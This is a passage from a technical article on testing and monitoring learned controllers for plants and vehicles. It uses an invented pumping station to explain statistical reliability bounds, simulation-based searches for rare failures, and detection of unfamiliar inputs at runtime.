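|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | One per 280 hours, or about 12 days |
| 35,000 hours (4 years) | One per 11,700 hours, or about 16 months |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | One per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years |

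The column could fail far less often than once every 16 months, but its clean record alone can't show that. Demonstrating a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours in this way would take about 34 years without a failure. That rate is the limit for the lowest of the four safety levels for continuously operating safety functions in IEC 61508, a widely used industrial standard (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*). The highest level would take about 34,000 years.

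The same arithmetic applies to the simulated drone. After 20 successes in 20 flights, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one flight in seven. Senczyszyn and colleagues ran too few tests to support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training and in wind up to 4.5 metres per second, where it had already failed once in 20 flights.

The rule also depends on conditions that real plants rarely meet in full.

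**Staff must notice every failure.** If they notice only half, the bound doubles, and four clean years can't exclude one failure every eight months.

**Hours must be independent.** Suppose a policy is vulnerable only during freezing rain, which falls for ten hours a year, all in one storm. Four years of operation include 40 such hours but only four independent trials, one per storm. The other 35,000 hours provide no evidence about how the policy handles freezing rain. A policy with an even chance of failing in each storm would get through all four about 6% of the time, so a clean record can't rule out such a policy at the 95% level.

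Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence in a system that the evidence would justify if the assessor had some doubt about independence. As failure-free running accumulated, this confidence rose at first but eventually fell back towards zero, because even an unreliable system can run for a very long time without failing if easy conditions tend to persist.

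**Conditions must stay the same.** The 840 hours at ENEOS were all in winter, so they provide no evidence about summer operation. Sometimes nobody has recorded the condition that matters. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

**The controller must stay the same.** Retraining can change a policy's behaviour anywhere in its operating envelope, including where it used to work. Unless engineers can show that the old evidence still applies, *n* goes back to zero. A controller retrained every year then never accumulates more than 8,760 hours, which is too few to rule out one failure every four months. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a bad fix to ordinary software can make the program worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain high confidence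 in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

### How often will the next failure be new?

The rule of three applies when there have been no failures. If an operator has a list of past failures, a different formula estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a type not on the list. Good (1953) published it in *The population frequencies of species* and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing. It was originally used to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches belongs to a species not yet seen.

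The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of recorded failures. If we remove one failure from the records, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. Repeating this for every failure gives the fraction whose type would have been new, given all the others.

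Suppose the pumping station has recorded 40 failures, six of which are the only examples of their type. The chance that the next failure is of an unrecorded type is about 6/40, or 15%. If the 40 failures happened over four years, operators should expect about 1.5 failures a year of unrecorded types.

The estimate is rough and, on average, slightly too high. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends it to software developers as a conservative bound for deciding when to release a program. But in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of cases. An operator who needs a bound that holds more often than that would need to add a margin.

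It can also mislead in more serious ways:

- **The types may be too broad or too narrow.** One label for all 40 failures makes the estimate zero, and 40 unique descriptions make it 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied a related measure to the situations that a machine-learning system meets, using data from wearable motion sensors. With a fine enough division, about 95% of situations, weighted by how often they occur, had fewer than five examples. That says at least as much about the division as about the system.
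- **Engineers may have fixed the known types.** If they repaired every one perfectly, the pumping station would have only about 1.5 failures a year, but all of them would be new. The share would rise from 15% to 100% while the station became safer.
- **The records may list each type only once.** Databases often merge duplicate reports. Every type then looks unique, and the estimate is meaningless.
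- **The mix of failures may have changed.** Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used the formula for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. The method assumes that the frequency of each type stays roughly constant, and its results cover only inputs that the tool can generate. A retrained policy breaks the first condition, and a simulator without expensive nights breaks the second.

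The formula also ignores severity. An unseen type might waste some electricity or leave a town without water.

### The limits of testing, and what prior evidence adds

In the early 1990s, two papers argued that testing alone could never show that software was reliable enough for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

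Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could do better by repeatedly fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start with a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. For example, after four years without failure, the observer should give the system a 50% chance of surviving four more.

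Most plant controllers don't need one-in-a-billion reliability, particularly if they have a good guard layer. They also make decisions slowly, which makes them easier to test. If a simulator takes a tenth of a second per decision, it can run the pump controller through 300,000 simulated hours in three weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that slow systems were an exception in theory if engineers could test them much faster than real time.

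But three weeks of simulation only show that the controller is reliable in the simulator. If simulated electricity prices always fall by midnight, the policy will pass 34 simulated years and fail on the first real night when prices stay high. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted. The Darmstadt heating controller suggests that this doubt is justified, since its shortfall was almost four times as large on the real network as in simulation.

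Littlewood and Strigini held that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, so their work did not set a fixed limit. Nor did they conclude that engineers should stop quantifying reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

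The main way to extend the limit is to use prior evidence, such as simulator results, inspections and experience with similar systems. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as extra hours. An engineer with 35,000 failure-free hours who wants an even chance of running another 100,000 without failure needs prior evidence equivalent to 65,000 hours, which is hard to justify. A vendor's record provides only limited support. If all five of its earlier controllers met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, chance of meeting it, even assuming all six are comparable.

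*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced **conservative Bayesian inference**, which lets assessors state only the beliefs they can defend instead of describing their beliefs completely. The calculation then covers every complete set of beliefs that fits their statement and takes the most pessimistic result.

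Suppose the pump engineers are 90% confident, before deployment, that the controller fails less than once per million hours. They want to be 95% confident that it fails less than once per 100,000 hours. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief sits just above that target, where a long clean run is hardest to distinguish from success. After *n* clean hours, their confidence is at least

0.9e^(−*n*/1,000,000) / [0.9e^(−*n*/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−*n*/100,000)]

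Starting from 90%, confidence reaches 95% after about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, instead of 34 years. After four years it is 92.5%. Prior evidence therefore saves much time, but most of the final confidence comes from the engineers' initial estimate. If they based that estimate on a simulator that included no expensive nights, four years without a failure would do little to correct it.

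Researchers also disagree about whether risk estimates should be cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better "to be candid than conservative", because deliberately pessimistic figures can distort later decisions. A utility might, for example, spend its budget on a pump controller with an inflated risk figure and neglect a worse problem elsewhere. This is a good argument when assessors have solid prior evidence. With a new kind of controller they often have little, and a worst-case figure at least makes that lack of evidence visible.

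Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend these methods in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, which derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure. Their 2026 paper applies the approach to classifiers in driverless vehicles, such as a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger.

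Salako and Muhammad found that a supposedly conservative analysis can be too optimistic if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred. In one example with two failures, confidence in the monitor grew as successes accumulated if the analysis ignored the failure types, but stayed at zero if it included them. The initial assumptions allowed for the possibility that the monitor was incapable of one kind of error. A single error of that kind ruled this out, and in the worst case the best remaining explanation was that the monitor was unreliable and had been lucky. If the log doesn't record failure types, assessors can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of them and use the lowest value.

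This is a practical reason for a plant to record whether a tank overflowed or ran dry, not just that staff switched the controller off. But the 2026 results are mathematical, use made-up data, and hold only between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. Other researchers have extended the method to carry evidence across an update if there is reason to believe the new version is better. Waymo's August 2025 release, which started the school-bus failures, shows that such a belief can be wrong.

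## How can simulation bring out failures that occur only in rare conditions?

A simulator that generates conditions at their natural frequencies simulates ordinary days almost all the time. In a rare-event search, engineers steer it towards unlikely conditions in which the controller fails. This can cut the runs needed to find a failure by a factor of thousands, but measuring how often failures happen is harder.

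### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims. Let *x* be everything that varies between simulated runs, such as weather, demand and sensor errors, and *p*(*x*) the probability of those conditions.

| Aim | What the search has to find | What engineers can do with it |
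|---|---|---|
| Any failure | One *x* for which the controller breaks a requirement | Diagnose and repair it |
| The likeliest failure | The failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) | Decide what to repair first |
| How often failures occur | The total probability of all failing *x* | Compare the controller with a safety target |

Some newer methods are designed to produce many failures in proportion to their probability, rather than only the most likely one, so that every failure mode has a chance to appear.

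These aims can conflict. The quickest way to collect failures is often to repeat whatever worked last time, but this produces hundreds of versions of one failure and doesn't show how often any of them would happen.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for any run that breaks a stated requirement. For the invented pumping station from the last section, the requirement might be that the tank level never drops below 10%. A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a night when the level falls to 60% and a night when it falls to 11%. Falsification instead uses a score, usually called robustness, which here is the lowest level during the run minus the 10% limit. The first night scores 50 and the second scores 1. A negative score means the controller has broken the requirement.

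An optimisation program then changes the electricity prices, the demand or the sensor errors, runs the simulator again, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers can also combine requirements. If two conditions must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two.

Score-guided search works only if the score changes gradually as the inputs get closer to causing a failure. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that would make a simulated automatic transmission leave a gear in less than the required 2.5 seconds. For two of the four gears, their search found no violation in any of ten attempts, because many different inputs gave the same score and so the score could not guide the search. Another program, FReaK, which approximates the system with a simpler linear model, found a violation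 every time.

Falsification alone also ignores *p*(*x*), the probability that the conditions occur. The program might find that the tank drains when the whole town fills its swimming pools during a blizzard. Engineers can limit each input to a plausible range, but a combination of plausible extremes can still be extremely unlikely.

### Importance sampling

To estimate how often a controller fails, engineers need to account for probability. The standard method is importance sampling. They draw conditions from a different distribution *q*(*x*), under which failures are common, and then correct for having done so:

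estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *F*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each failure is weighted by the ratio *p*/*q*, so if *q* makes a condition 1,000 times as common as it really is, a failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the town's daily water demand follows a normal distribution, and *x* is how many standard deviations it is above average. The tank runs dry if *x* exceeds 4. The probability of that on any given day is about 3.2 in 100,000, or one day in 86 years.

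With ordinary sampling, the relative error of the estimate is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), where *p* is the failure probability and *n* is the number of simulated days. To reduce the error to 10%, the engineers need about 3.2 million simulated days, which would take more than five weeks to compute at one second per day.

If they instead draw *x* from a normal distribution centred on 4 rather than 0, about half the runs fail, and each failure gets the weight e^(8 − 4*x*). The average of the squared weights, counting successful runs as zero, is about 5.5 times *p*². The relative error is therefore √((5.5 − 1)/*n*), which reaches 10% at about 450 runs, and the computer finishes these in under eight minutes.

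The choice of *q* can also hide a failure mode. Suppose the tank overflows when demand is more than 3.5 standard deviations below average. This happens about once in 12 years, seven times as often as the tank runs dry. But a distribution centred on 4 produces such a low demand only about three times in 100 trillion draws, so the engineers would see no overflows in their 450 runs. They would estimate one failure in 86 years, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is about one in ten years.

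The formula is still correct, because the average over infinitely many runs would include the overflows. But the engineers can't learn about them from the 450 results. About 13,000 ordinary simulated days would have had a 95% chance of including an overflow, so in this case the slower method would have been better at finding the more common failure.

### Learning from weaker versions of a controller

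In real problems, engineers don't know in advance where to centre *q*. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave an influential early answer for learned controllers. It tested policies trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car around a track without hitting a wall and to keep a simulated humanoid standing.

A typical fully trained humanoid policy fell only once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for anyone to learn a pattern from its falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in its training, when it fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. Then they generated many starting conditions, ran the fully trained policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

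| Median number of episodes to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling. They needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the reduction for finding a single failure, which was about 3,100-fold. Unlike a search, which can stop at the first failure, an accurate estimate has to include every important kind of failure.

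They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. Using the guided method, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

The predictor is useful only if the finished policy fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. Waymo's school-bus failures began with a software update, so records from earlier releases might have misdirected a search. If the predictor underestimates the risk of failure in some conditions, the importance-sampling estimate will often be too low, as with the overflowing tank. Uesato and colleagues suggested running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, and it would protect against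 missing a fairly common failure but not a very rare one.

### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures develop over several steps, so a search has to choose a sequence of disturbances and not just a starting condition. In adaptive stress testing, a second program learns, usually by reinforcement learning, to disturb the controller until it fails. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box, so engineers don't need access to the controller's code. For the pumping station, one round would go like this:

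1. The simulator is in some **state**: the tank level, the pump speeds and the time of day.
2. The stress-testing program chooses a **disturbance** for the next hour, such as extra demand.
3. The controller sets the pumps, and the simulator computes the next state. It also returns the probability of the disturbance and whether the tank has run dry.
4. The program receives a **reward** and uses it to improve its later choices.

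The usual reward gives the program log *p*(disturbance) at each step, which is lower for less likely disturbances, and subtracts a penalty only if the run ends without a failure. The penalty grows with the distance from failure, such as how much water was left in the tank.

The reward uses a logarithm because, if the steps are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the logarithms of the step probabilities, so the most likely failing sequence has the highest total reward.

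For example, suppose hourly demand is normally distributed, and the tank runs dry after either one hour at 4 standard deviations above average or four hours at 1.5. Leaving out constants, an hour at *x* standard deviations above average contributes −*x*²/2 to the log-likelihood. The single spike, followed by three average hours, totals −8. The four moderately busy hours total 4 × (−1.125) = −4.5, so they are e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely. An engineer who tested only large spikes would miss the more likely failure.

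*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's best-known use, on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the development team. Their results contributed to the system's certification case. They also developed a version that compares a system with a baseline, which for ACAS X was the older collision-avoidance system, TCAS. A plant could use the same approach to look for conditions in which a retrained policy fails but the old one didn't.

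### A ship that turns the other way

Sitorus and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. The stress-testing program controlled two other vessels and could give each up to five new waypoints. It trained on 100 traffic situations and then produced a collision in 68 of them.

This doesn't mean that the ship would collide in 68% of real encounters, because the program's reward encouraged the other vessels to steer towards an interception, which ordinary captains try to avoid. The reward also favoured smooth courses, but these aren't necessarily likely. Sitorus and colleagues measured success on the same 100 situations they used for training, so the result also doesn't show how well the program would do in new traffic.

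Their next experiment is more useful for anyone who updates controllers. They changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard and ran the same stress-testing program against it. Collisions fell from 68% to 19%, but most of the apparent improvement arose because the program had learned to beat the old system. After further training against both versions, the program caused collisions in 55% of the situations with either one.

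A search has to be retrained when the controller changes, which can take a lot of computing time. In this study, a full training run took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores.

### Diffusion models and exponential tilting

Adaptive stress testing often settles on one pattern of disturbances that causes failures and repeats it, a problem called mode collapse. Diffusion-based failure sampling is meant to produce more variety. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of whatever it was trained on, in this case sequences of disturbances.

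The engineers start with ordinary random sequences, run them in the simulator, and score how close each came to failure. They keep the most dangerous ones, retrain the diffusion model on these, generate a new batch and repeat. The model also receives each sequence's score as an input, so it can learn from near misses before it has seen any failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), the method matched the true distribution of failures better than earlier methods on five test problems, with sequences of up to 1,200 numbers. On a toy problem, including the score cut the number of rounds needed from eight to four.

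Khandait and colleagues use a diffusion model differently. They train it once on ordinary runs and then shift its output towards failures by exponential tilting:

*p*_β(*x*) = *p*(*x*) e^(β*S*(*x*)) / *Z*

*S*(*x*) is a score that should be higher for more dangerous runs, β sets the strength of the shift, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. In the water-demand example, if *S*(*x*) = *x* and β = 4, tilting turns the normal distribution centred on 0 into the one centred on 4. Khandait and colleagues show that the tilted distribution is the closest to the original among all those that raise the average score by the same amount.

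Tilting makes failures more common only if the factor e^(β*S*) is larger, on average, for failing runs than for successful ones. If one in 10,000 untilted runs fails, and the average factor is 1,000 times as large for failing runs, about 9% of tilted runs will fail. A poor score can give failing runs a smaller average factor than successful ones, in which case tilting makes failures rarer.

Khandait and colleagues also argue that their method avoids a bottleneck in searches that choose only the inputs. Suppose one night in 100 has persistently high electricity prices, and the tank runs dry on one in 100 of those nights. A search that only picks high-price nights would still have to simulate about 100 of them, on average, to see the tank run dry once. Their model covers both the inputs and the resulting behaviour, so tilting it makes both the high prices and the dry tank more common. This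 advantage disappears when the simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, because, as they show, tilting inputs and behaviour together is then equivalent to tilting the inputs alone.

The experiments used conventional vehicle models, not learned controllers. Several of the requirements concerned the distances between five cars driving in a line. On one of these, FReaK and the new method both succeeded in all ten attempts, but FReaK needed 110 simulations on average, and the new method needed 10 to 18. On another, FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts, and the new method in at most three.

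The count of 10 to 18 leaves out the 4,000 example runs used to train the diffusion model. Engineers can reuse the trained model for other requirements on the same system, but each use would avoid only about 95 simulations, so they would need to test roughly 40 equally hard requirements to make up for the training runs.

### Searching for collisions in a commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on simple academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied two of them to the driving software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The software's planner chooses a path with ranked rules and then refines it by mathematical optimisation, so it is not a learned policy. The study therefore shows what the search methods can do with a mature system, but not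 how learned controllers fail.

In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the search program adds an error to the vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. The errors are normally distributed around zero, and their spread grows with distance.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Share ending in collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
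|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The percentages are shares of deliberately disturbed runs, so they don't estimate how often the truck would crash. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs without a collision only show that the collision rate in this scenario and noise model is probably below 0.15%. The comparison also slightly overstates the search methods' advantage, because it leaves out the 1,000 training runs each used before the final test. With those included, each method used 1,300 runs, compared with 2,000 for random sampling, and still found collisions when random sampling found none.

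Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, but the collisions it found here were far less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling. The totals differ by almost 1,400 on a logarithmic scale, which is an enormous gap even though they cover runs of different lengths and are only roughly comparable. Warner and colleagues had limited time for tuning and suggest that longer training would help. On these results, adaptive stress testing needed less computation to produce a collision, but diffusion-based sampling produced more plausible ones.

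The 300 diffusion-based runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classified four of the collisions as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, and blamed the other five on the planner. This distinction is useful but not always clear-cut, because a planner can make a collision unavoidable by reacting too late.

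#### Sorting the failures

Because hundreds of failing runs are hard to interpret one by one, Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to sort 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. Each run is a long list of lengthwise and sideways position errors at every time step. PCA finds a few patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce most of the differences between the lists.

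They then clustered the results with a standard method and obtained three groups. They worked backwards from each group to reconstruct a typical sequence of errors, which they called an "eigenfailure". When they fed these sequences back into the simulator, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. The largest values came just before the collision, so engineers know which moments to examine first.

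This is a practical way to reduce many crashes to a few reproducible test cases, but the three groups may not be distinct failure modes. A failure mode includes a mechanism, and the groups describe only the errors that trigger it. Errors from two groups could expose the same weakness in the planner. The first three patterns also explained only 40% of the variation in the lengthwise errors, so they leave out much of the detail.

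Some of what remains comes from the search program. A collision required errors to the left, but the program also added unnecessary errors to the right. An engineer who trusted the reconstructed sequences might try to fix a sensitivity to rightward errors that the truck doesn't have.

### Testing a cheap system and a costly one together

A simulator may produce failures that don't happen on the real equipment and miss ones that do. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes using a few tests of the target system to correct the results of many tests of a cheaper proxy.

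The method starts with some target tests and trains a model to predict how badly the target will do in other scenarios. For each candidate scenario, it then combines these predictions with proxy results from similar scenarios:

estimated severity = average of (*r* − β*s*) over *n* paired cases + β × average of *s* over *k* extra proxy runs

Here *r* is the predicted severity on the target, *s* is the severity on the proxy, and β depends on how closely the two vary together. Suppose *r* averages 0.5 and *s* averages 0.4 in the paired cases, but *s* averages 0.6 over many extra proxy runs. The paired cases were probably milder than usual. If β is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the proxy has no relation to the target, β is zero and the proxy results don't affect the estimate.

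The program next tests the target in scenarios that have a high estimated severity and differ from those already tested. It adds the results to its data and repeats the process until the testing budget runs out.

One of the four experiments used a real four-legged robot as the target and, as the proxy, a simulation of the robot walking under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With 30 tests of the robot, about 60% of the scenarios chosen by the new method exceeded the error limit, compared with 50% for the best-known rival method. For the most severe errors, the figures were 20% and zero. Parashar and colleagues ran this comparison only twice, so the difference between 60% and 50% could easily be chance, but the difference for the most severe errors is more encouraging.

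Another experiment paired real driving images with synthetic copies, which served as the proxy. Adding the proxy raised the share of tests that exposed a failure from 14% to 24%, with the same number of samples. The correlation between proxy and target was about 0.5. In a driving-simulation experiment, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures, and the proxy hardly helped. Engineers can't know whether a proxy correlates well enough to help until they have tested the target.

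Predictions from simulation are hard to check on real infrastructure, because operators will not drain a town's water tank to test one. The target system, on which the predictions are checked, would usually have to be a more detailed simulator, or the real plant with its guard layers active and the test stopped early. Parashar and colleagues allow the target to be a high-fidelity simulator, but that simulator would still differ from the plant.

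### Conditions that nobody put in

A search can find combinations of disturbances that nobody thought of, but only among the kinds of disturbance its designers included. It would find the pumping station's flaw only if it could keep the electricity price high all night. In the truck study, the program could alter only the perceived position of one vehicle, so it could not make the truck fail to detect that vehicle or put ice on the road.

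The probabilities are also assumptions. Warner and colleagues treated their noise distribution as a limit that any acceptable sensor must meet, rather than measuring real sensor noise. They argued that a truck with such a sensor should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This avoids an expensive measurement and ties each failure to a specification that engineers can check.

The argument is weaker if real errors persist from one time step to the next. The likelihood calculation treats errors at different time steps as independent. Under that assumption, an error of 2 standard deviations in the same direction for 20 steps is e^(−40) times as likely as no error, which makes it practically impossible. But a slightly misaligned sensor would produce exactly that pattern from a single fault. If the misalignment is normally distributed, the pattern is e^(−2) times as likely as no error,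 or about one-seventh as likely. Engineers who ranked failures by the first calculation would put this one at the bottom of the list.

Khandait and colleagues' diffusion model doesn't need to be accurate for a failure to count, because the simulator checks each candidate. But they note that stronger tilting can also magnify the model's mistakes, and they leave the size of this effect to future work. The check confirms only that a failure occurs in simulation, and Warner and colleagues state that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

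Simulated failures are still useful. If a failure depends on a mistake in the controller's logic, engineers can often confirm the mistake without reproducing the whole event. A failure that nobody can confirm is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to add an interlock, before retraining the policy, because retraining against a flaw in the simulator could make the controller worse on the real plant.

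### When has a search covered enough?

There is no agreed way to measure how much a search has covered. To follow ISO 21448, developers need to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is low enough, but they can't show this with a list of failures found by steering a simulator. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help directly either, because a steered search doesn't produce failures at their natural frequencies.

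One early proposal was to measure neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that become active during testing. It resembles code coverage, a common measure of how much of an ordinary program's code the tests have run. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider neuron coverage weak evidence, citing research in which higher coverage did not necessarily expose more faults. A unit in the pump controller could be active on thousands of harmless days, so a test that activates it is little evidence of whether the tank can run dry.

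Zheng and colleagues propose measuring coverage in terms that describe the system and its hazards. For the pumping station, engineers would ask whether testing has included:

- the relevant objects, conditions and changes between them, such as a pump breaking down while the price is high
- every known failure mode and hazardous combination
- conditions close to the limits of safe operation, including the moment when a guard layer takes over

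This is a better basis for an argument about safety because the people who run the plant can interpret a gap in coverage. But it is a research agenda rather than an established measure, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with five settings each have almost ten million combinations. Engineers could cover all 1,125 pairs of settings from different conditions, but they might miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

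Parashar and colleagues instead measure coverage as the average distance between the failures found, using a numerical description of each scenario. In their driving-image experiment, a version of the method that looked only for variety scored 0.91 for coverage but found failures in 11% of its tests. The full method scored 0.78 and found them in 24%, while a version that ignored variety scored 0.48 and found them in 32%. Coverage fell as the failure rate rose, so a high coverage score can accompany few failures. Distance is also an imperfect guide to what caused a failure, since two very different scenarios may expose the same defect. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a description in which distances are meaningful.

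Uesato and colleagues argued that if importance sampling reliably gives the right failure probability, it must be sampling all the important kinds of failure, because badly undersampled ones would make the estimates vary wildly. This argument is convincing when the right probability is known, as it was for them because they had separately run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Without such a check, the estimates can look stable because a failure mode has never appeared, as with the overflowing tank.

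A less demanding check is to run several different search programs and compare what they find. Sitorus and colleagues trained three, which caused collisions in 68, 58 and 54 of the 100 traffic situations. In one situation, only the program with the lowest total found a collision, by sending a slow vessel across at a wide angle and then turning it sharply. An engineer who had kept only the program with the highest total would have recorded that situation as safe. If a new search program finds failures that the others missed, the search isn't finished. If it finds none, the programs may have found every failure they can reach, or they may all be missing the same failures, most obviously because they use the same simulator.

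## How can operators notice, while the controller is running, that something new is going wrong?

Testing doesn't find every failure mode, so operators also have to watch for new ones while the controller runs. They can monitor three general signs of trouble: inputs unlike the training data, a process that doesn't respond as predicted, and commands that a guard layer blocks.

### Three separate signals

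Any of these signals can appear without the others, as some invented events at the pumping station show.

| Event | Unfamiliar inputs | Unexpected response | Blocked command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heatwave pushes the electricity price to a record, and the policy copes | Yes | No | No |
| A worn pump delivers 10% less water than it should | No | Yes | No |
| The policy orders full speed when the tank is almost full | No | No | Yes |
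| The policy holds the level so steady that the stored water goes stale | No | No | No |

None of the three signals reveals the failure in the last row. When the level barely changes, little fresh water flows in, and the disinfectant in the old water decays. The policy behaved the same way in training, so its inputs look familiar. The pumps respond as expected, and the interlocks check only the level. The town would need a separate test of water quality to find the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that detecting unfamiliar situations does not guarantee that a controller performs well in familiar ones.

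The signals also arrive at different times. On the night when electricity stays expensive, the unfamiliar combination of a late hour and a high price appears well before the tank runs low. An interlock that starts the pumps when the tank is a quarter full might not act until hours later. The earlier signal gives staff more time, but it is weaker evidence of a failure, because a policy may handle many unfamiliar situations well.

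### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings is from the average of the training data. It takes into account how much each reading normally varies and which readings tend to vary together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use its square as a score:

*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the list of current readings and μ is the list of their averages in training. The matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The small term λ*I* keeps the calculation stable when some readings nearly duplicate each other.

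With two readings, each expressed as *a* and *b* standard deviations from its average, and a correlation of *r* between them, the formula (without λ) becomes

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the pumping station's training data include the electricity price and the number of hours from noon. The price usually falls as the hour gets further from noon, with a correlation of −0.8. At about 11 p.m. on an ordinary night, the number of hours from noon is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the price is 1.5 below, so *d*² is 2.5. On the expensive night, the price is instead 1.5 above average, and *d*² is 22.5. If the readings followed a normal distribution, only one in 1,000 would have a *d*² above 13.8. Separate checks on the hour and the price would raise no alarm, since both values are common.

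The method works best when the training data form one roughly oval cloud. A plant with distinct summer and winter patterns produces two clouds, and the average of the two may be a state that never occurs but scores as perfectly normal. Measuring the distance to the nearest few training examples avoids this, but the software then has to store and search the training data.

Both versions miss readings that are plausible but out of date. If a network fault delivers every reading ten minutes late, each one still looks familiar. To detect the delay, the software has to compare the readings with the controller's most recent actions.

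### Predicting how the process will respond

For that comparison, engineers can train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state of the process from its current state and the controller's command. Each network starts with different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the operating data.

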